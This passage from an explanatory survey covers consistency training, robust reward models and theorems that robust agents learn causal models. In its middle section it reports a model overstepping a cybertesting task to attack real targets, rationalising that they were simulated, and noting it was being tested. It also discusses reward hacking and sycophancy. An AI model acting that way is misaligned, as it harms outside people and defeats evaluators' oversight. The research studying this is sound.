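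Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. They gave the same prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model and measured the divergence between the two models' probability distributions. The divergence was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while attempts at reward hacking varied widely. Their explanation fits the results for smaller models. It would also fit the reversal at 70 billion parameters if larger models hack more coherently, but nobody has tested whether they do.

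### Why the same training reduced sycophancy in one study and increased it in another

Output-level training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt to the altered prompt. Suppose a model answers correctly on 90% of clean prompts and on 60% when a misleading opinion is added. Perfect copying raises the 60% to 90%. If the model were right on only 30% of the clean prompts, perfect copying would lower the 60% to 30%, and the two sets of answers would match just as well.

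Africa and Mani attribute their disagreement with Irpan and colleagues to the models each team started with. Irpan's team started with ordinary models, which usually answer a clean prompt without sycophancy. The models with an implanted fault were already so sycophantic, according to Africa and Mani, that their answers to clean prompts often contained the fault too. That is plausible even for clean arithmetic questions, which contain no opinion to agree with, if the models had learned a general style of validation from their 20 examples. The fixed pattern in their answers suggests that they had. Africa and Mani's models also lost general ability, while the models that Irpan's team trained kept most of theirs.

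Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods can make a model "consistently *unsafe*". In their refusal experiments, they kept only training prompts on which the model had originally behaved well.

The choice of what to match also has side effects. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which a model's replies sound more and more distressed as a user keeps rejecting its work. In the one model they tested for this, output-level training almost eliminated the failure, while all three activation-level methods made it worse. For sycophancy, the new activation-level methods did better than output-level training, so results for one fault don't reliably predict results for another.

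### Pairs that must differ and pairs that must match

All the training so far rewards agreement. Pres and colleagues also describe a requirement for changes that should alter the answer, called equivariance:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)),

where g changes the input and g′ is the corresponding change in the output. For example, a model that accepts a new fact should reject statements that contradict it. They also recommend combining any consistency objective with an ordinary training objective, to rule out trivial solutions such as a constant reply.

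*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that trains reward models on both kinds of pair. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and those scores guide the language model's training. The reward model may learn to prefer long or neatly formatted answers because the answers people preferred often had those features. The language model can then raise its score more by padding its answers than by improving them.

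A language model makes pairs whose scores must differ by listing the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewriting an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse. The researchers make pairs whose scores must match by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so differences in length or style should not make one score higher. This avoids having to list every nuisance feature, but calling the pair a tie is sometimes wrong, because a harmless irrelevant answer may be better than a harmful one.

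Let Δ be the first answer's score minus the second's, and let σ(Δ) be the probability of preferring the first. When the first answer is better, the loss is −log σ(Δ). When the two are tied, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], which is lowest when the scores are equal.

| Score difference Δ | Loss if the first answer is better | Loss if the answers tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

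A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have the lowest possible loss on the ties but a loss of 0.69 on every other pair. A model that preferred longer answers would have a higher loss on ties whose answers differ in length. Consistency training on matching pairs alone includes only ties, so it cannot penalise a model for ignoring differences that should change its output.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Crome raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model on this test from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%, while an earlier method for making reward models robust reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's gain was in safety and reasoning, and accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed. Crome also did better than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant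 additions.

In the most relevant comparison, every version of Crome trained with matching pairs, whose scores must be equal, did better on average than a version trained only on pairs whose scores must differ. Srivastava and colleagues did not test a version that added only matching pairs. They also rely on a language model to list the qualities that matter, so if the list omits a quality, no pair will teach the reward model to respond to it.

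### Knowing that the target is real

A model can describe a feature correctly when asked and still fail to respond to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a serious case in July 2026, while testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to attack a real software project. No real-world harm resulted.

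*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes later replays of the situation in a simulation. In some replays, the researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This is a sensitivity test, because that fact should be enough to stop an attack. It did not lower the attack rate. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

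The separate question checks whether the model can understand the new information, as "Is this patient male?" did after the gender swaps. But here the information should have changed the model's behaviour, and Mythos 5 behaved as before even though it could draw the right conclusion.

It is still too strong to say that the model knew the target was real and attacked anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of a simulation. This happened to be true in the replays, but the model had reasoned the same way during the original incident, when the targets were real. The model may have believed the conclusion while it worked, or the reasoning may have been an excuse that had little effect on what it did. Its answer to a separate question cannot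 settle which, because the question puts it in a different situation.

At least three questions can have different answers in such a case: whether the model gives the right answer about a fact when asked, whether its activations carry the fact while it is acting, and whether the fact influences what it does. The replay tested the first and the third. To test the second, researchers would have to examine the activations during the task. Others did this with vision models and found that the inner layers contained the true count while the models' answers gave the familiar one.

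Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested, which makes the lower attack rate harder to interpret.

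Consistency training could in principle make a model's descriptions of actions agree with its behaviour. Pres and colleagues distinguish between training the descriptions to match the behaviour and training the behaviour to match the descriptions. Either method would make Mythos 5 more consistent, but training its behaviour would teach it not to attack, while training its descriptions could teach it to stop calling the attack harmful.

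## When robustness proves that an agent has a causal model

Tests of behaviour cover only the changes that somebody tries. Some theorists instead assume that an agent acts well after every change of a certain kind, and work out what it must have learned to do so. Under strong assumptions, it must have learned a causal model, which specifies what affects what in the environment and with what probabilities.

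### When an optimal policy has to respond

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as a graph whose nodes are chance variables, decisions and utilities. The environment determines the chance variables, the agent makes the decisions, and the utilities measure how well the agent achieves its goal. An arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct effect, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the variable at the start of the arrow before deciding.

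In a diagram for the parcel robot, the customer's order affects the label and the colour, and the robot observes both. The utility is 1 if the parcel goes in the right bin and 0 otherwise, so it depends directly on the label and the chosen bin.

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues say that a variable has a "response incentive" if, under every optimal policy, changing it would change the decision in some cases. To find such variables, they first delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that adds nothing useful to the others. For example, an app that has a user's step count gains nothing from a walking-distance estimate based only on that count (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, 2019). The second step is to look for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision. If there is none, at least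 one optimal policy doesn't respond to the variable. If there is one, the graph allows a response incentive, but whether one exists depends on the probabilities.

Colour adds nothing once the robot has read the label, so the arrow from colour is removed from the graph and only the label's is kept. An optimal robot can therefore ignore colour. But if every north parcel is red and every south parcel is blue, sorting by colour is also optimal. Some optimal policies then don't respond when only the label changes, so the label has no response incentive. If the colour matches the label only 95% of the time, sorting by colour is no longer optimal, and the label has a response incentive. The graph is the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion cannot compare the strength of incentives, and that applying it requires already knowing the causal relationships.

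The criterion can also show that accuracy conflicts with an invariance test. In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, but gender does not affect the grade. An optimal predictor can ignore gender, but every optimal predictor may have to change its prediction when a change in an applicant's race changes their school. Removing the school from the predictor's inputs removes this path from race to the prediction.

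### What a robust agent must have learned

Everitt and colleagues start with a known graph and work out how an optimal policy behaves. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) do the reverse and recover the graph from the agent's behaviour. They measure behaviour by regret, defined here as the gap between the agent's average utility and the best possible average in the same environment.

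According to their main theorem, an agent with zero regret after every change in a large class must have learned the causal model of its environment. An observer could work out from the agent's policies alone which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, for all the variables that influence the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret. The theorem has several assumptions:

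- The agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its utility. This holds for a weather forecaster but not for a driver.
- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The variables include every common cause of two others, and each variable has finitely many possible values.
- The changes include setting any variable to a fixed value, or altering it by a rule that depends only on its own value. They also include all combinations and random mixtures of such changes, and hiding observations from the agent.
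- The agent knows which change has happened.
- The observer knows which variables exist and how the utility depends on them.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments that meet these conditions. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

The second assumption excludes agents that can succeed by always doing the same thing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model under the proof of the 1970 good regulator theorem. That theorem is reputed to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

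Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them, so making good decisions requires knowing how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

### How changes of action reveal probabilities

A small example shows how the proof works. A sprinkler may wet a pavement, and an agent earns one point for guessing correctly whether the pavement is wet. The agent cannot see the sprinkler or the pavement, but it knows how people have interfered with them.

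Suppose somebody turns the sprinkler on with probability q and otherwise dries the pavement. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. If the sprinkler wets the pavement with probability p, the pavement is wet with probability qp. The best guess is "dry" when qp is below 1/2 and "wet" when it is above. An observer who sees the agent switch guesses at q = 0.625 can therefore calculate that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

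The observer then repeats this with the sprinkler off and with the sprinkler left alone, this time soaking the pavement in the remaining cases.

| Sprinkler, with probability q | Pavement, otherwise | Agent switches at q = | Chance of a wet pavement in the sprinkler case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned on | Dried | 0.625 | 80% |
| Turned off | Soaked | 0.667 | 25% |
| Left alone | Soaked | 0.781 | 36% |

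The difference between 80% and 25% shows that the sprinkler affects the pavement. If the sprinkler normally runs a fraction s of the time, the last row gives 0.8s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.36, so s = 0.2. The general proof also works backwards, from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, then to the causes of those. It identifies a variable's direct causes by changing one other variable at a time while holding the rest fixed.

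The observer learns much less while the agent's guess stays the same. If the observer never tries a q above 0.5, an optimal agent guesses "dry" every time, whatever p is, because qp cannot exceed 0.5. A guess of "dry" at q = 0.6 shows only that p is at most 0.83. An agent that always guesses "dry" would never switch, but it doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because it is wrong whenever somebody soaks the pavement. (Invariant causal prediction also compares environments to find causes, but it looks for a statistical relation that stays the same.)

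The theorem also limits what training can guarantee. On ordinary days the sprinkler is on more often when the pavement is wet, but that correlation is generally not enough to determine whether the sprinkler wets the pavement or wet pavement sets off the sprinkler. Without further assumptions, no training method that uses only such data can guarantee good guesses after somebody turns the sprinkler on.

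### Finite tests and small mistakes

Ten well-chosen tests can locate a switching point to within about a thousandth of the original range, since each test can halve the range that remains. But there may be many switching points to find. With ten binary variables, finding the direct causes of one may require trying all 512 combinations of the other nine.

More fundamentally, the theorem assumes low regret after every change in the class, which no finite set of tests can establish by itself. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

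Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* what can go wrong when the observer has data from only one environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. They construct two causal models that agree exactly about the results of both treatments in ordinary patients but disagree about patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. The table gives the chance of a good outcome under each model.

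| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that acts optimally on either model gives ordinary patients treatment B, so watching it treat more of them would not reveal which model it has learned. For a patient on the drug, an AI with the second model would switch to A, so continuing with B would be evidence for the first. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a decision in an untested environment, particularly if the condition that the new environment imposes was already common in the data.

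If the agent can make small mistakes, its switching points give only a range for each probability. Suppose the sprinkler agent may have a regret of up to 0.05. If it switches at q = 0.625, the observer can conclude only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. Suppose also that the pavement is wet 75% of the time even with the sprinkler off. A similar test could give a range of 0.71 to 0.79 for that probability. The two ranges overlap, so the observer could not tell whether the sprinkler had any effect.

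*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a commentary, argues that the proof for imperfect agents also needs three assumptions that Richens and Everitt do not state. The agent must not choose at random, its regret must be low for each possible observation, not just on average, and its switching points must be slightly shifted versions of the optimal ones. The sprinkler agent could violate the third assumption by alternating between "wet" and "dry" as q rises from 0.60 to 0.65, without its regret exceeding 0.05. The commentary acknowledges that these assumptions might follow from the stated ones. The objection does not affect the theorem for agents with zero regret.

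### When actions change the environment

The original theorem excludes driving and most games because the agent's actions in them affect what happens next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to such cases, including some with several agents or incomplete observations. Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes an algorithm for recovering the model. The algorithm requires an agent that always acts optimally, and it does not recover the probabilities for variables that the decision directly affects, which for a driving agent could include the car's speed.

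Richens, Abel and colleagues change the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent can observe everything in an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules. It pursues goals with up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is a relative failure rate. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals, and its action reveals which one is more achievable. From such choices, the observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

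√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 50% is at most about 10.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, it is at most about 2.1 points, so a competent agent might treat that event as impossible. A rare event can still matter a great deal, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents whose goals all concern the next step don't need such a model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Even so, the recovered model had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

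Adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. If the sprinkler and the pavement always change in the same time step, an agent can plan without knowing which affects the other. But once somebody interferes with one of them, the agent needs to know this.

Theorists relaxed several assumptions in 2026. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that act partly at random or cannot see everything, although an observer recovers a less accurate model from random agents. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also allow incomplete observations, but their environments restart regularly so that an observer can repeat a test. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) limits average regret instead of worst-case regret.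 The recovered model predicts the effects of actions, but without further assumptions it cannot determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

### Having a causal model and pursuing the right goal

An agent can meet the conditions of these theorems without consulting anything like a causal model. A table that lists the best guess for every possible change to the sprinkler and the pavement would also have zero regret, and an observer could calculate the same probabilities from it. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* therefore calls the term "world model" misleading. Richens and colleagues similarly note that their own theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

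The same commentary objects that Richens and Everitt's agent is told which change has happened, whereas a real agent has to infer this from its observations. Richens and Everitt had argued that being told makes the task easier, so an agent that has to infer the change must know at least as much. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies what an agent's memory must contain when the agent receives only its own past observations and actions.

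The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. Suppose another sprinkler agent earns a point for each wrong guess. It says "wet" when q is below 0.625 and "dry" when q is above that. It switches at the same values of q as the first agent, so it has the same causal knowledge but the opposite goal.

Opposite goals are easy to detect, but other wrong goals may lead to the same actions as the intended goal in every training environment. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may then produce one that pursues the wrong goal in other environments. This is called goal misgeneralization. Low regret after a change in the environment would rule it out for that change, but developers can measure regret only for the changes they test.

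A causal model does not determine an agent's goal either. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate model is enough to find a good policy for any utility that depends on the same variables. An agent that reliably reached the end wall in CoinRun, wherever someone put the wall, would need to know a great deal about the level. A more accurate causal model would help the agent reach the wall more often, but the agent would still run past the coin.
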